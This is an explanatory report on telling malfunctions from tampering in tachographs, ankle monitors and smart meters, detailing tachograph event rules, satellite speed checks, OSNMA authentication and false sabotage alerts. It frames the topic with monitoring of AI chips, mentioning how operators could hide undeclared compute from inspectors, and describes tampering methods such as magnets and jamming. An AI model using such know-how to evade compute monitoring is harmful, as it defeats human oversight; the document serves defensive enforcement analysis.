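# Telling device malfunction from tampering in tachographs, ankle monitors and smart meters

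## Why is a broken monitoring device hard to tell from one that was tampered with?

Tachographs, ankle monitors and smart electricity meters record what a person does so that a road inspector, probation officer or electricity company can check it. The person being monitored usually has the device in their cab, on their leg or on the wall of their house, and may benefit from tampering with it. The devices also break down on their own. When a record has gaps or odd readings, whoever relies on it has to work out whether a fault or a person caused them, often from evidence that either could have left.

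A *fault* is an unintended malfunction. *Tampering* is deliberate interference with the device or its data, and a *tamper alert* is a warning from the device of possible tampering with its case, strap, sensor, power or data. Telling faults from tampering would also be difficult under proposed international agreements to monitor AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, because chips fail too. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) works from one such draft agreement and asks how far electricity records could expose undeclared chips.

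### What the three devices do

A tachograph is the recorder in the cab of a truck or coach that stores when the driver drove, rested, did other work or waited on call, along with the vehicle's speed and distance. The European Commission's overview page *Tachograph* lists the tachograph's aims as preventing driver fatigue and ensuring good working conditions, road safety and fair competition. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the equipment consists of a motion sensor, whose signal represents speed or distance, and a vehicle unit with a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two drivers' cards. Inspectors and the haulage company may read the data, which the company needs to meet its own legal duties. A driver whose record shows rest while the truck is moving can drive for longer than the law allows. The company then gets more work out of the truck and can undercut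 rivals that follow the rules.

An ankle monitor, or tag, reports on someone whom a court, prison or immigration authority has released under conditions. The *Technical note* (2026) to the official tagging statistics for England and Wales lists bail, community sentences, release from prison and immigration bail among its uses. The simplest kind enforces a curfew by radio. Community Justice Scotland's *Introduction to electronic monitoring* explains that a unit in the wearer's home alerts a control centre if it picks up no signal from the tag during curfew hours. Location tags use satellite positioning to follow the wearer all day and detect whether they enter forbidden areas, and alcohol tags test the wearer's sweat. A wearer who defeats the device can go out at night, approach a person the court has told them to avoid, drink, or disappear.

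A smart meter measures a customer's electricity use in short intervals and transmits the readings. The US Energy Information Administration's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States* counts a meter as "advanced" if it records use at least hourly and supplies the data to both utility and customer at least daily. A customer who defeats a meter gets electricity without paying for it. *Utility detects tampering or theft at customer site* (McGrath, 2006), a planning document for the Californian utility Southern California Edison, divides theft into interference with the meter and bypasses, which carry current around it.

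### One trace, two causes

A sensor registers a physical condition, such as an open circuit, a lost signal or a drop in current, but not its cause. The National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016), a voluntary US standard for ankle monitors, defines circumvention as an action "intended to frustrate or defeat" the system's proper function, but nothing in a strap measures intent. The standard's definition of "alert" covers both tampering and a low battery.

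A truck's motion sensor normally sends a steady stream of data to the vehicle unit. The stream stops if a cable chafes through or a connector corrodes, but also if somebody deliberately interrupts the connection. EU law sorts such records into "events", which may result from a fraud attempt, and "faults", which may result from a malfunction, so neither label establishes the cause. Clock corrections raise the same difficulty. When the EU changed the rules on how tachographs store them, it wanted to separate corrections due to causes such as maintenance from those that follow a possible tampering attempt or malfunction, but it kept these last two in the same group.

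Many ankle monitor straps contain a conductor or an optical fibre, and cutting it sets off an alert. A cracked clip or a worn strap can break the circuit too, and on some systems the same alert goes out when staff fit a new device or swap equipment. Lost satellite signals are just as ambiguous. *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision*, a brief from CJTEC, a US centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, describes weak signals indoors, underground and among tall buildings as a common source of false alarms, but it also describes wearers who shield the device on purpose. Some products have sensors meant to detect shielding, though somebody still has to respond to each alert.

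The warning sign with a meter is usually a drop in recorded consumption, which can result from a bypass, a worn meter that under-records, or a family going on holiday. Utilities use the term *non-technical losses* for electricity lost for reasons other than the physical resistance of the grid, and *Electricity Theft Detection using Machine Learning* (2017) includes broken meters and reading or billing errors under that heading, alongside manipulation and bypasses. Opening up the meter may not reveal the cause either, because *Key Management Systems for Smart Grid Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2018) lists physical damage, software problems and human tampering as possible reasons for a component's failure.

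A person can also cause a real malfunction without meaning to steal anything. McGrath describes a contractor who removes a meter for ordinary electrical work and puts it back afterwards. The meter transmits the same removal message as it would if a thief had taken it out. If the contractor damages it or refits it badly, it gives wrong readings from then on.

A flat battery on a location tag is also hard to interpret, because the battery may have aged, the charger may have failed, or the wearer may have forgotten or chosen not to plug it in. The UK government's guide *Electronic tags* tells wearers to charge the tag for at least an hour a day and warns that a flat battery is a potential breach, which could return them to court or prison. This rule makes the exact cause matter less, because the wearer has a duty to keep the device running.

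Tampering is harder to identify because a person who interferes with a device has every reason to make the result look like a breakdown and to report it as one. An honest user whose device broke will therefore give the same explanation as a cheat.

### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

| What happened | Authority finds tampering | Authority finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered | Real tampering caught | Real tampering missed |
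| The device failed | Honest user punished | Honest user cleared |

Missed tampering mostly hurts people who have no part in the monitoring. When tachograph tampering is missed, other road users share the motorway with an exhausted driver, and hauliers who obey the rules lose business. Missed ankle monitor tampering can harm victims of crime. Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* connects missed and ignored alerts with later violence by people under supervision. Electricity theft raises prices for other customers, McGrath notes, and an altered meter can burn or kill the thief, a bystander or a utility worker.

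The opposite error, mistaking a malfunction for tampering, harms the user. A driver may be fined for a worn-out sensor, and a household may be billed for electricity it never used. The harm is most serious for people wearing ankle monitors, since a false alert can send them back to jail. Brookings also reports that wearers have to leave work and walk around outside when the device loses its signal, and that some lose their jobs as a result.

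Even correctly dismissing an alert takes time, because someone has to look at it first. Officers who spend their days on meaningless alerts have less attention for real tampering, and CJTEC warns that slow responses may encourage wearers to keep testing the limits. Making the device less sensitive would reduce the workload, but some real interference would then trigger no alert.

Tampering can also go undetected at more than one stage. Parshall separates the screen that picks out suspicious sites from the inspection that follows. The screen may not flag the right site, or the inspector may go there and find nothing because the operator has moved the equipment, disguised it or switched it off. Both steps must succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply, and a very good screen cannot make up for inspections that usually fail.

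### How to count the errors

Figures on the reliability of monitoring are easy to misread because they count errors out of different totals.

- The *false alarm rate* is the chance that an untampered device raises a tamper alert in a given period, such as a month. The total here is honest devices over time. An agency choosing between two models of ankle monitor would want this number.
- The *false alert share* is the share of all alerts raised that turn out not to be tampering. The total is alerts. An officer who has just received one would want this number instead.
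- The *hit rate* is the share of inspections that confirm tampering or theft. The total is inspections, whatever prompted them: an alert, a tip or a routine visit.

A low false alarm rate does not guarantee a low false alert share, because the share also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common tampering is among all monitored devices. Where almost everyone is honest, even rare errors by honest people's devices can outnumber the alerts that tampering causes. Measuring the false alert share also requires finding out what caused each alert. If officers leave most alerts unchecked, the share among the checked ones may be quite different from the share among all alerts.

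Hit rates can mislead because they depend on where inspectors choose to go. A utility that inspects only the most blatant cases can have a high hit rate and still miss most of the theft on its network. A visit that finds no evidence of theft does not prove the customer innocent, because the evidence may have gone before the crew arrived.

None of these measures counts undiscovered tampering. Parshall has a similar problem, with no data on the chance that a visit to the right site succeeds, so the calculations use several assumed values. Anyone estimating how much tampering a system misses also lacks data, unless they stage some tampering and check whether the system catches it.

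### Who loses when nobody knows

When an investigation cannot establish the cause of an irregularity, the legal *burden of proof* determines which side loses. Suppose a meter has a broken seal and nobody can say how it broke. The customer wins if the electricity company bears the burden, and loses if the burden is on the customer.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the court or regulator must be before it finds tampering. It differs from the burden of proof, which determines who has to supply the evidence. Criminal courts in English-speaking countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The same broken seal and usage record might therefore be enough to make a customer pay for missing electricity but not to convict them of theft.

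A *presumption* is a rule that allows or requires a court to infer one fact from another unless someone rebuts it. A law might, for instance, presume intent from a broken meter seal. The customer would then need evidence to the contrary, such as a repair record or signs of storm damage. How fair this is depends a good deal on whether the person can get such evidence. A driver, a tag wearer or a householder rarely has the tools to look inside the device, and someone else may hold the data. CJTEC notes that tracking data belong to the supervising agency in some cases and to the vendor in others.

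### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators can draw on the device's own records, an independent second source, physical examination, and patterns across many devices.

The device's own records include alerts, logs, time stamps and self-test results. They cost little to collect and arrive quickly. For example, McGrath notes that a log supports a claim against whoever removed a meter if it shows that the meter worked properly until it was removed and went wrong once it was back in place. The weakness of these records is that they come from the equipment in doubt. Smart tachographs can transmit warning flags to inspectors by radio as a truck passes. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023), a guide for inspectors, presents these flags as a way to choose which trucks to stop. The inspector still has to check the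 information at the roadside.

An *independent second source* measures the same thing without sharing the first device's sensor, power, software or custodian. In its technical rules for smart tachographs, the European Union asked for additional, independent sources to corroborate vehicle movement data, and these tachographs compare the motion sensor with satellite positions. The satellite receiver is only partly independent because it is in the same truck with the same driver. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which one or why. A home visit is more independent of an ankle monitor's electronics. CJTEC relays advice from the US federal courts to combine such visits with location data, which are "not definitive" about compliance.

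Inspectors can open, test and look over a device for signs of tampering. The EU's periodic tachograph inspection includes a check that nobody has attached a manipulation device, and a utility can send someone to look at a meter's seal and wiring. An added device is hard to explain as wear. A broken seal is weaker evidence because it does not identify who broke it. Sometimes an official did, and the guide by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants includes a standard form for control officers who remove or break a tachograph seal.

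Patterns across many devices can reveal what a single device does not. If hundreds of devices of one model misbehave in the same way on the same day, the likely explanation is a *common-cause failure*, one defect or disturbance that affects them all, because hundreds of people would rarely decide separately to cheat in the same way at the same time. Electricity companies can also use the energy balance, which compares the power entering a branch of the grid with the total that customers' meters record. As Parshall explains, the difference that remains after ordinary losses gives an estimate of the load that no meter accounts for. This can narrow the search to one branch, but a bypass and a meter that has stopped counting leave the same gap, so a crew still has to inspect the site.

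## How does a tachograph separate possible fraud from a fault?

A tachograph classifies problems by their symptoms. If it loses power or stops receiving data from the gearbox, it records the problem and the time under a heading that EU law associates with either fraud or malfunction. Newer tachographs also compare their data with satellite data, which makes a false record harder to produce, but a broken sensor and a blocked one can fail this comparison in the same way.

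### From the gearbox to the record

The motion sensor usually sits on the gearbox and sends electrical pulses as a shaft turns. Annex IC of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out what the vehicle unit must do with these pulses. The annex covers smart tachographs, the generation with satellite positioning and a radio link to inspectors, which new trucks have had to carry since June 2019.

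The vehicle unit counts the pulses to calculate speed and distance. It treats the truck as moving once it has received more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds. For a truck whose sensor gives 8,000 pulses per kilometre, that is about half a kilometre per hour, so even crawling in a queue registers as movement. The unit then automatically sets the driver's activity to "driving". When the pulses stop, it switches to "work", which the driver can change to "rest" by hand. If somebody suppresses the pulses on a motorway, the unit can record hours of driving as rest.

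Only someone with a workshop card can connect a new sensor, because the vehicle unit has to be in calibration mode. During this procedure, called pairing, the vehicle unit copies the sensor's identification data, and the sensor stores the date, the time and the vehicle unit's serial number. The two parts also set up a secret key. Afterwards the sensor sends encrypted messages alongside its plain pulses, and the vehicle unit checks the pulses against the messages. A swapped sensor, or a false signal fed into the cable, should fail this check.

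Encryption cannot correct a bad measurement, though. A magnet can disturb the sensor before the data are encrypted, so the vehicle unit receives authentic messages containing a wrong count. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied such attacks, and after its report the European Union called for protection against magnets.

In some vans, a longer part of the signal's path is unprotected. According to the European Commission, vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes on paid international journeys have also needed tachographs since July 2026. Where a motion sensor cannot be fitted mechanically, the rules allow an adaptor that takes its signal from the vehicle's own sensors. The vehicle unit treats the adaptor as an ordinary motion sensor, so the signal is not authenticated between the wheel and the adaptor.

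The vehicle unit stores the speed for every second of at least the last 24 hours of movement. It also logs abnormal operations, usually with the start and end times and the cards inserted. The files that a company or an inspector downloads carry a digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the data since the tachograph signed them, but not that the sensor measured the truck's movement correctly.

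The tachograph also doesn't keep full details of every event. For power interruptions, it stores the longest one from each of the last ten days that had any, plus the five longest of the past year, with a count of similar events on the same day. A loose connection that cuts the power forty times in a morning may therefore leave one detailed entry and a count. The times of most of the cuts are lost, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether they came at every pothole or only towards the end of the driver's legal hours.

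### Events and faults

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines an *event* as an "abnormal operation detected by the digital tachograph" that "may result from a fraud attempt", and a *fault* as one that "may result from an equipment malfunction or failure". The tachograph has to warn the driver of both, and the reason for the warning stays on the display until the driver acknowledges it. This gives drivers a chance to report the problem and makes it harder for dishonest ones to claim they didn't know about it.

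Annex IC turns these definitions into specific triggers. The table lists the main technical events, with thresholds from the text as amended to February 2020. The right-hand column gives an ordinary breakdown that could have the same effect; this column is not part of the rules.

| Event | When the tachograph records it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruption | The sensor or vehicle unit loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | Loose power connection |
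| Motion data error | The normal data flow from the sensor stops, or the data fail an integrity or authentication check | Chafed cable |
| Vehicle motion conflict | Satellite data contradict the motion sensor | Failing sensor |
| Time conflict | The internal clock and satellite time differ by more than one minute | Defective clock |
| Absence of position information | No satellite position arrives during more than three hours of accumulated driving | Broken aerial |
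| Security breach attempt | Something else affects the security of the sensor, vehicle unit or external satellite receiver | Corrupted memory |

Several exceptions remove predictable false events. The voltage drop when the engine starts does not count as a power interruption. The motion comparison pauses on ferries and trains, where a truck travels without turning its wheels. None of the triggers in the table operates while a workshop calibrates the device, so the system depends on honest workshops. The vehicle unit records each workshop's name and card number and any settings it changes.

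Ordinary drift is unlikely to push the clock past the one-minute limit and cause a time conflict, although a defective clock still could. In approval tests the clock may drift by at most two seconds a day, and in service the tachograph resets it from satellite time every 12 hours. At the maximum drift, the clock would take 30 days without correction to be a minute wrong, and the time conflict event does not apply after 30 days without a valid satellite signal.

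Many other events concern cards and driving, such as a card expiring in the slot, a driver inserting a card while driving, or the truck speeding. A driver who forgets to renew a card can therefore produce an entry in the same legal category as someone who attacks the vehicle unit.

The list of faults is shorter and has only two types. One is the failure of a tachograph card during use. The other is a failure in the recording equipment, which includes the vehicle unit's internals, the printer, the display, downloading, the motion sensor, the satellite receiver, the roadside radio link and, if there is one, the interface to other on-board systems.

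The Commission has since added triggers for the second version of the smart tachograph, including one that extends the motion data error. According to the tachograph manufacturer Stoneridge, the device now also records this event if the speed calculated from the pulses rises from 0 to more than 40 km/h within one second and then stays above 40 km/h for at least three seconds. No loaded truck accelerates that fast, so the jump suggests that the pulses came back while the truck was already moving. Somebody may have stopped blocking the sensor, or a poor contact may have closed again. Stoneridge says the event can last until the truck next stops, up to four and a half hours later, so a long entry in the log does not necessarily mean long interference.

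Another new trigger is the "GNSS anomaly", which the tachograph records when its satellite receiver detects an attack or when satellite messages fail authentication. GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system, the general term for GPS, Europe's Galileo and similar services.

### When the label points the wrong way

If a loose cable interrupts the power for a quarter of a second, the tachograph records an event, but the entry doesn't show that the cable was the cause.

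Magnetic tampering, by contrast, can appear in the log as a possible malfunction. Annex IC lets manufacturers choose between a sensor that is immune to magnetic fields and one that reacts to them. If a field disturbs a sensor that reacts, the vehicle unit stores a "sensor fault", even though the EU had specifically tried to prevent this kind of attack. An immune sensor gives better protection, but the rules do not require it to record the attempt.

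Advice to drivers uses "fault" in its ordinary sense. Fleet Planner's *Error Code 20*, a British vendor's help page on the sensor fault code, recommends switching the ignition off and on, looking for loose cables, and going to an approved tachograph centre if the error remains. These steps are sensible for an honest driver, but they do little to establish the cause, because an error that clears could have come from a cable the driver pushed back in or a magnet the driver removed.

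The label also affects how long the evidence lasts. A motion conflict can stay in the memory for a year if it is among the five longest. The tachograph keeps the ten most recent equipment faults of each type, plus the first after the last calibration. If a sensor fault keeps recurring, new records soon replace most of those between that first one and the latest ten.

The labels are still useful, because a failed authentication deserves a closer look, while a printer fault is a poor reason to suspect that someone has falsified driving hours.

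### Checking the wheels against the satellites

The vehicle motion conflict is a more demanding test because it uses a second measurement. The motion sensor is still the main source of speed and distance data, but a smart tachograph must compare it with movement data from the satellite receiver and may also use other independent sources. If a driver blocks the motion sensor's signal while travelling at 80 km/h, the satellite data still shows the truck moving at that speed, even though the sensor on the gearbox registers no movement.

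Readings from the two sensors can differ even without tampering. Tyres wear, the sensors report at slightly different moments, and satellite speed can be wrong for a few seconds. The displayed speed may legally be off by up to 6 km/h in use. A test that flagged every difference would log many false events.

Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, describe how the rule dealt with this before the later revision. At least every 10 seconds the vehicle unit subtracts one speed from the other and ignores the sign. Five minutes give 30 such differences. The unit discards the six largest and averages the remaining 24:

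average = (sum of the 24 smallest differences) ÷ 24

The tachograph records a motion conflict if the trimmed mean of the differences between its speed readings exceeds 10 km/h. The trimmed mean discards the largest differences, so a few bad readings have no effect, but a lasting disagreement produces too many large differences to discard.

The three researchers, all at the Joint Research Centre, tested the rule on real journeys. They fitted three vehicles with satellite receivers and read the wheel speed from the on-board diagnostic system. Two of the vehicles repeated a closed route on the centre's campus in Ispra, Italy, for about four hours each. The third made a return trip on Italian motorways, about 130 km each way, with a top speed of around 120 km/h. They collected more than ten hours of data. They did not test any commercial trucks above 3.5 tonnes because of cost and logistics.

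The rule produced no false alarms on untouched data. Individual differences occasionally came close to 10 km/h, mostly when the motorway car was slowing down or stopping, or because of small gaps in the diagnostic data from one of the campus vehicles. The trimmed mean removed these spikes. It stayed below 1 km/h on the campus and was slightly higher on the motorway, but still far under the limit.

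Ten hours without a false alarm is weak evidence about how often false alarms occur across a whole fleet. Even if they occurred about once every three hours, roughly one ten-hour test in twenty would have none. The distance from the threshold is more reassuring, since the average would have had to be many times larger to trigger an event. But the researchers did not test dense city streets, where tall buildings degrade satellite reception and speed changes more often, and left that to future work.

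#### Tunnels and gaps

Tunnels cut off the satellite signal, and the motorway route had three. In the two short ones, the receiver repeated its last valid speed. These interruptions lasted less than 15 seconds in total and produced one bad reading, which the rule discarded. In the third tunnel, about 670 metres long, the signal was missing for 28 seconds. The receiver repeated the old speed for ten seconds and then reported zero, again for too short a time to affect the result.

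Borio and colleagues then lengthened the gap artificially. Gaps of up to 60 seconds didn't affect the trimmed mean, because it discards six values and a 60-second gap produces six false zeros. At 110 km/h, each additional zero adds 110 ÷ 24, or about 4.6 km/h, to the average, so two or three more are enough to cross the threshold.

They also tried the median, the middle value of the 30 differences. It tolerated gaps of up to 150 seconds, since half the readings have to be wrong before it moves much. Using the median would mean fewer false events in long tunnels, but the tachograph would also take longer to record a real disagreement.

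In practice a tunnel should not cause a motion conflict, because the rules suspend the event when no satellite position is available. The experiment shows what happens if the receiver keeps supplying data during an outage. Jamming also removes the satellite position, so it stops the comparison too. That leaves only the separate event for missing positions, which takes more than three hours of driving to appear and does not show whether the cause is a jammer or a broken aerial.

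#### Which manipulations the rule caught

The researchers altered the recorded data in two ways to imitate cheating. First, they shifted one speed series in time against the other, which resembles a simple replay of old satellite signals. The trimmed mean crossed 10 km/h at a delay of about six seconds on the campus and ten seconds on the motorway, where speed was steadier. Smaller delays went undetected, as they should, because sensors that haven't been tampered with are also slightly out of step. A recording from an unrelated journey would produce a much larger difference.

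Then they scaled the wheel speed down, as a driver might to hide speeding. The smallest reduction the rule caught was about 10% on the motorway, where the average speed was 110 km/h, and about 30% on the campus, where it was 33 km/h. Both are roughly 10 km/h, and smaller reductions go undetected. This gap matters less for driving hours, because a truck that reports 70 km/h instead of 80 is still recorded as driving. To record driving as rest, the reported speed must be zero, which at normal road speeds is a reduction of far more than 10 km/h.

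The researchers conclude that a cheat now has to falsify both sensors at once and consistently. That follows from their results, provided the second sensor is independent. But the experiment included no broken motion sensors. A sensor that fails on the motorway produces the same difference as one that somebody has blocked, so the rule would record a conflict for both.

### Authenticating the satellite signal

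When a tachograph uses satellite data to check the gearbox sensor, that data also becomes a target for tampering. Borio and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attack. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signal. *Spoofing* sends invented signals that lead the receiver to a false position. *Meaconing* rebroadcasts genuine signals from an earlier time, which can make a moving truck appear parked. An attacker can also replace the data after it leaves the receiver.

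Galileo uses Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) to defend against forged signals. The satellites broadcast a short authentication code for their navigation data and release the key needed to check it only later. A forger cannot calculate a valid code in time because the key is not yet public. When the key arrives, the receiver verifies that it belongs to Galileo and uses it to check the stored data. If the check fails, the tachograph can record a GNSS anomaly.

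OSNMA authenticates the content of the messages. Rebroadcast genuine signals still carry genuine codes, so the receiver also has to detect that they are late, and the comparison with the motion sensor remains useful. OSNMA also cannot protect data on the way from a separate receiver to the vehicle unit, so the tachograph rules require authentication on that link too. A failed check does not implicate the driver, because the truck may have passed someone else's transmitter.

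According to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), a company report from a meeting with the Commission's transport department, all newly registered vehicles had to have the final version of the second smart tachograph, with OSNMA, from 24 December 2025. Older units remain on the road, and an absence of anomalies means less in trucks that have them. The Commission was expected to adopt new technical specifications during 2026, according to the same report, with provisions for occasional passenger services and possibly better enforcement. The Commission describes these specifications as "upcoming" on its tachograph page.

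### Reading tachographs from the roadside

Inspectors can stop only a small part of the traffic, and the smart tachograph's radio link helps them decide which trucks to pull over. The tachograph transmits data only when the authorities' equipment requests it. The vehicle unit prepares new encrypted and signed data every 60 seconds while the ignition is on.

The European Union limits the data a tachograph sends to what inspectors need to decide whether to stop a truck. The data include the latest security breach attempt, the longest power interruption, motion data errors, motion conflicts, driving without a valid card, clock adjustments and the dates of the last two calibrations. A later amendment added driving beyond the maximum hours. The list also includes "sensor fault", so lawmakers evidently did not consider a reported fault a reason to let a truck pass.

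The transmission includes the tachograph's recorded speed, which inspectors can compare with the speed they observe from outside the cab. The recorded figure may be up to a minute old, so a small difference means little. A recorded speed of zero is much more suspicious if the truck has been travelling at motorway speed for several minutes, although a dead sensor would give the same reading.

By law, a remote reading may never lead to an automatic fine or penalty for the driver or the company. It can only prompt the authority to stop the vehicle and check it, and random checks continue as well. Authorities must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse, and must delete those data too if the roadside check does not confirm the suspicion. These rules protect drivers whose equipment merely broke. Because of the deletions, an authority that wants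 to know its share of false alerts has to count unconfirmed warnings as they occur.

Bulgaria's Road Transport Administration (2026) has seven antennas for remote reading and used them on 27 February and 11 March 2026 in the Blagoevgrad, Plovdiv and Haskovo regions. Inspectors examined 108 trucks and buses and found 27 violations, of which 15 concerned tachographs or driving and rest times. The other 12 included technical defects and missing documents.

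Inspectors found about 14 tachograph or working-time violations per 100 vehicles among the 108 vehicles, although one vehicle may account for more than one violation. The Road Transport Administration concludes that the antennas make inspections significantly more effective. Its figures cannot confirm this, because it did not report how many of the vehicles the antennas had picked out or how many violations random checks find on the same roads.

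Most of the violations involved misuse of working equipment. They included driving without a card, using another driver's card, failing to enter periods away from the vehicle and running a tachograph that had missed its inspection. The agency listed no manipulated sensors. Inspectors had to stop the truck to find some of these offences, because the radio link does not transmit manual entries and cannot show that the card in the slot belongs to someone else.

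## When have tachographs reported tampering that never happened?

New trucks in the EU have had to carry the second version of the smart tachograph since 21 August 2023. Within months, some of these devices warned of sabotage or satellite attacks when nobody had tampered with the trucks. Oversensitive software in one manufacturer's model caused some of the warnings, while trouble with satellite positioning affected every make. Authorities penalised some hauliers before the explanations reached them.

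### Acceleration that never happened

On 24 September 2024, Stoneridge sent its workshops a service letter, *New event !09, DTC 2480, for Abnormal acceleration*, about the new check for an impossible jump in speed. The company's SE5000 Smart 2 tachograph was logging this event on trucks that had accelerated normally, and drivers saw the message "Sensor Data Error". Stoneridge attributed the cases reported by then to software versions 1214 and 1619 and knew of no alleged tampering among them. It did not publish how many cases it had examined.

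Stoneridge gave inspectors two ways to recognise a false event. The first is that the event ends when the truck stops. This is weak evidence, because an event caused by a real jump also lasts until the next stop. At most, the timing suggests that the acceleration check produced the entry, rather than another problem with the same code, such as an interrupted data flow.

The second test, which checks the tachograph's second-by-second speed trace, is much better. If the trace shows no leap from 0 to more than 40 km/h, the event is false. The test works as long as the defect affects only the software that evaluates the speeds and not the stored speeds. A trace with a leap is less conclusive, since a poor contact can also cause one.

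A driver may need to save this evidence quickly, because the trace need only cover the last 24 hours of movement. Someone who drives nine hours a day reaches that total on the third day. Inspections have required 56 days of records since January 2025, according to Eurowag's *What You Should Know About Tachograph Errors* (2026), so an inspector may find the event weeks after the trace that would have cleared the driver is gone, unless somebody downloaded it in time.

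Remote downloads may have contributed to the false events. Hauliers need tachograph data to comply with the law, and many collect it without going to the truck, through a connection to its internal data network. Stoneridge advised companies that saw the event more than once to schedule these downloads for when the truck was standing still, and to have a workshop check the wiring if the event kept returning.

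Stoneridge said that neither the driver nor the workshop had to do anything about a false event. It informed CORTE, an association of road transport enforcement bodies, and asked the authorities not to punish drivers in these cases, though it could not require them to agree.

### "Hardware sabotage"

Version 1214 had already led authorities to penalise some Stoneridge customers over two other events, according to the company's letter of 20 February 2024 (Stoneridge, 2024). One event was a mismatch between the truck's movement and the driver's stored activity. The display then showed "hardware sabotage", which Stoneridge said had nothing to do with that event. The other was a GNSS anomaly, which warns of a possible attack on satellite reception. Stoneridge's engineers found that the software was too sensitive in both cases.

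Italy's Interior Ministry had by then told police how to handle the two events. Its circular, Dipartimento della Pubblica Sicurezza's *Tachigrafo STONERIDGE SE5000 Smart 2 Gen2 V2. Segnalazione anomalie sulla stampa eventi* (2024), went to the traffic police, the Carabinieri and other forces, and prefectures had to pass it on to municipal police. Officers had to ignore the mismatch event if it lasted less than 30 minutes, or if it lasted longer but the truck's average speed that day was below 80 km/h. They had to ignore the satellite event if it lasted ten minutes or less. The circular applies to software version 1214, which officers can identify from a printout of the tachograph's technical data.

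The rule about average speed excuses almost every case, because heavy trucks in the EU have speed limiters set to at most 90 km/h and so few of them average 80 km/h over a whole day. Stoneridge's letter contains the same thresholds, and neither the company nor the ministry explains them. The ministry was acting on a report from Stoneridge and probably took the figures from it. If so, police were relying on a manufacturer's judgement of its own product.

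Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) set no time limits. Its examiners can check whether the tachograph works properly, and they take no action if the false message is the only problem. The agency advised drivers to make a printout when the message appeared, to show at a roadside stop, but it could not say how inspectors in other countries would react. For that reason, the law firm JMW's *Error Message on Stoneridge SE5000 transitional smart 2 tachograph devices* (2024) suggested keeping affected trucks off international work if possible.

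Stoneridge promised new software, with approval expected in early April 2024. The Swedish Transport Agency (2024) approved a new revision of the device on 26 March. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists that revision as running version 1619. Six months later, 1619 was one of the two versions in the letter about false acceleration events, so the update had not ended false warnings.

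### One anomaly in every make

*Global connectivity issues with second generation smart tachographs*, a Trans.INFO trade news report, relays a warning from the Spanish hauliers' federation Fenadismer that second-version smart tachographs of all makes were misidentifying the truck's position and showing the message "GNSS anomaly 96". The devices still recorded driving and rest reliably, but they had trouble recording border crossings automatically. According to the tachograph manufacturer Continental (2025), those records matter because they document the posting of drivers abroad and cabotage, which is domestic haulage by a foreign company.

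The manufacturers notified the European authorities. Member states and their inspectors received the warning through CORTE and ROADPOL, the network of European traffic police forces. The manufacturers asked inspectors not to penalise drivers for violations that the equipment had caused. In the meantime, drivers who saw the message had to enter border crossings by hand, as they had done with first-generation devices. These entries also let honest drivers show that they were not trying to hide their crossings.

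When the same message appears in every make at around the same time, a defect in one company's software or a sudden wave of cheating is an unlikely cause. The actual cause is less clear. Trans.INFO's *New smart tachographs struggle with geolocation* reported an earlier complaint in which Fenadismer blamed aerials inside the cab. It said they lost the signal among tall buildings, on cloudy days or when they faced north, and that trucks might need external ones. Buildings do block satellite signals, and fewer satellites cross the northern part of the sky as seen from Europe. Clouds barely weaken these signals, so that part of the complaint is doubtful.

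Galileo's authentication signal, OSNMA, was also not ready when the new tachographs became compulsory, but the European Commission had refused to postpone them. The signal became active almost two years later, on 24 July 2025, according to TrasportoEuropa's *Galileo activates Osnma signal, enhancing tachograph tracking*. Eurowag describes rare cases in which faulty satellite data moved a tachograph's clock by as much as a year. The device then recorded a day or two in the future before returning to the right date, and Eurowag says nothing can prevent this without the authentication signal. An inspector could easily mistake such a record for evidence of a manipulated clock.

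### Fines for a missing signal

In Italy, hauliers complained of heavy fines for lost satellite reception. According to Trans.INFO's *Drivers receive high fines for 'lack of GNSS signal'*, inspectors wrote "lack of GNSS signal" in their reports and applied Article 179 of the Italian highway code. The fine is 866 to 3,464 euros. The driver also receives ten penalty points and may lose their licence for up to three months, and the company is jointly liable. Trans.INFO does not say how many fines there were or describe an individual case.

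Article 179 covers both manipulated tachographs and ones that do not work, so an officer can apply it without deciding which they have found. A table of infringements from Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle infrastrutture e dei trasporti, 2025) also places tachographs without an authorised seal under this article. A driver whose aerial failed may therefore fall under the same article as one whose tachograph lacks an authorised seal.

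Trans.INFO argues that the inspectors were wrong because EU rules treat a lost signal as an "anomaly" and not as a failure. This defence is risky because EU law classes these anomalies as events, the category it associates with possible fraud. A better defence is that the tachograph was still working. Continental's manual for drivers, *Digital tachograph DTCO 4.1*, supports this. When the device reports that it has had no position for more than three hours of driving, the driver only has to acknowledge the message, but if the motion sensor and another source disagree about the truck's movement, the driver must also consult a workshop.

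Trans.INFO also recommends citing the Interior Ministry's circular, but this will help few drivers because the circular covers only two events on one Stoneridge model with one software version. It does not mention a general loss of signal, and drivers with Continental devices cannot use it.

#### Jamming from outside the truck

A driver can also lose the satellite signal because of somebody else's transmitter. Trans.INFO cites the Council of the European Union's *Call for common actions in response to Global Satellite Navigation Systems (GNSS)* (21 May 2025), a note in which Lithuania, Estonia and Finland blame Russia and Belarus for jamming and spoofing around the Baltic Sea. Lithuania recorded 556 cases involving aircraft in March 2024 and 1,185 in January 2025. Poland's monthly figure rose from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025.

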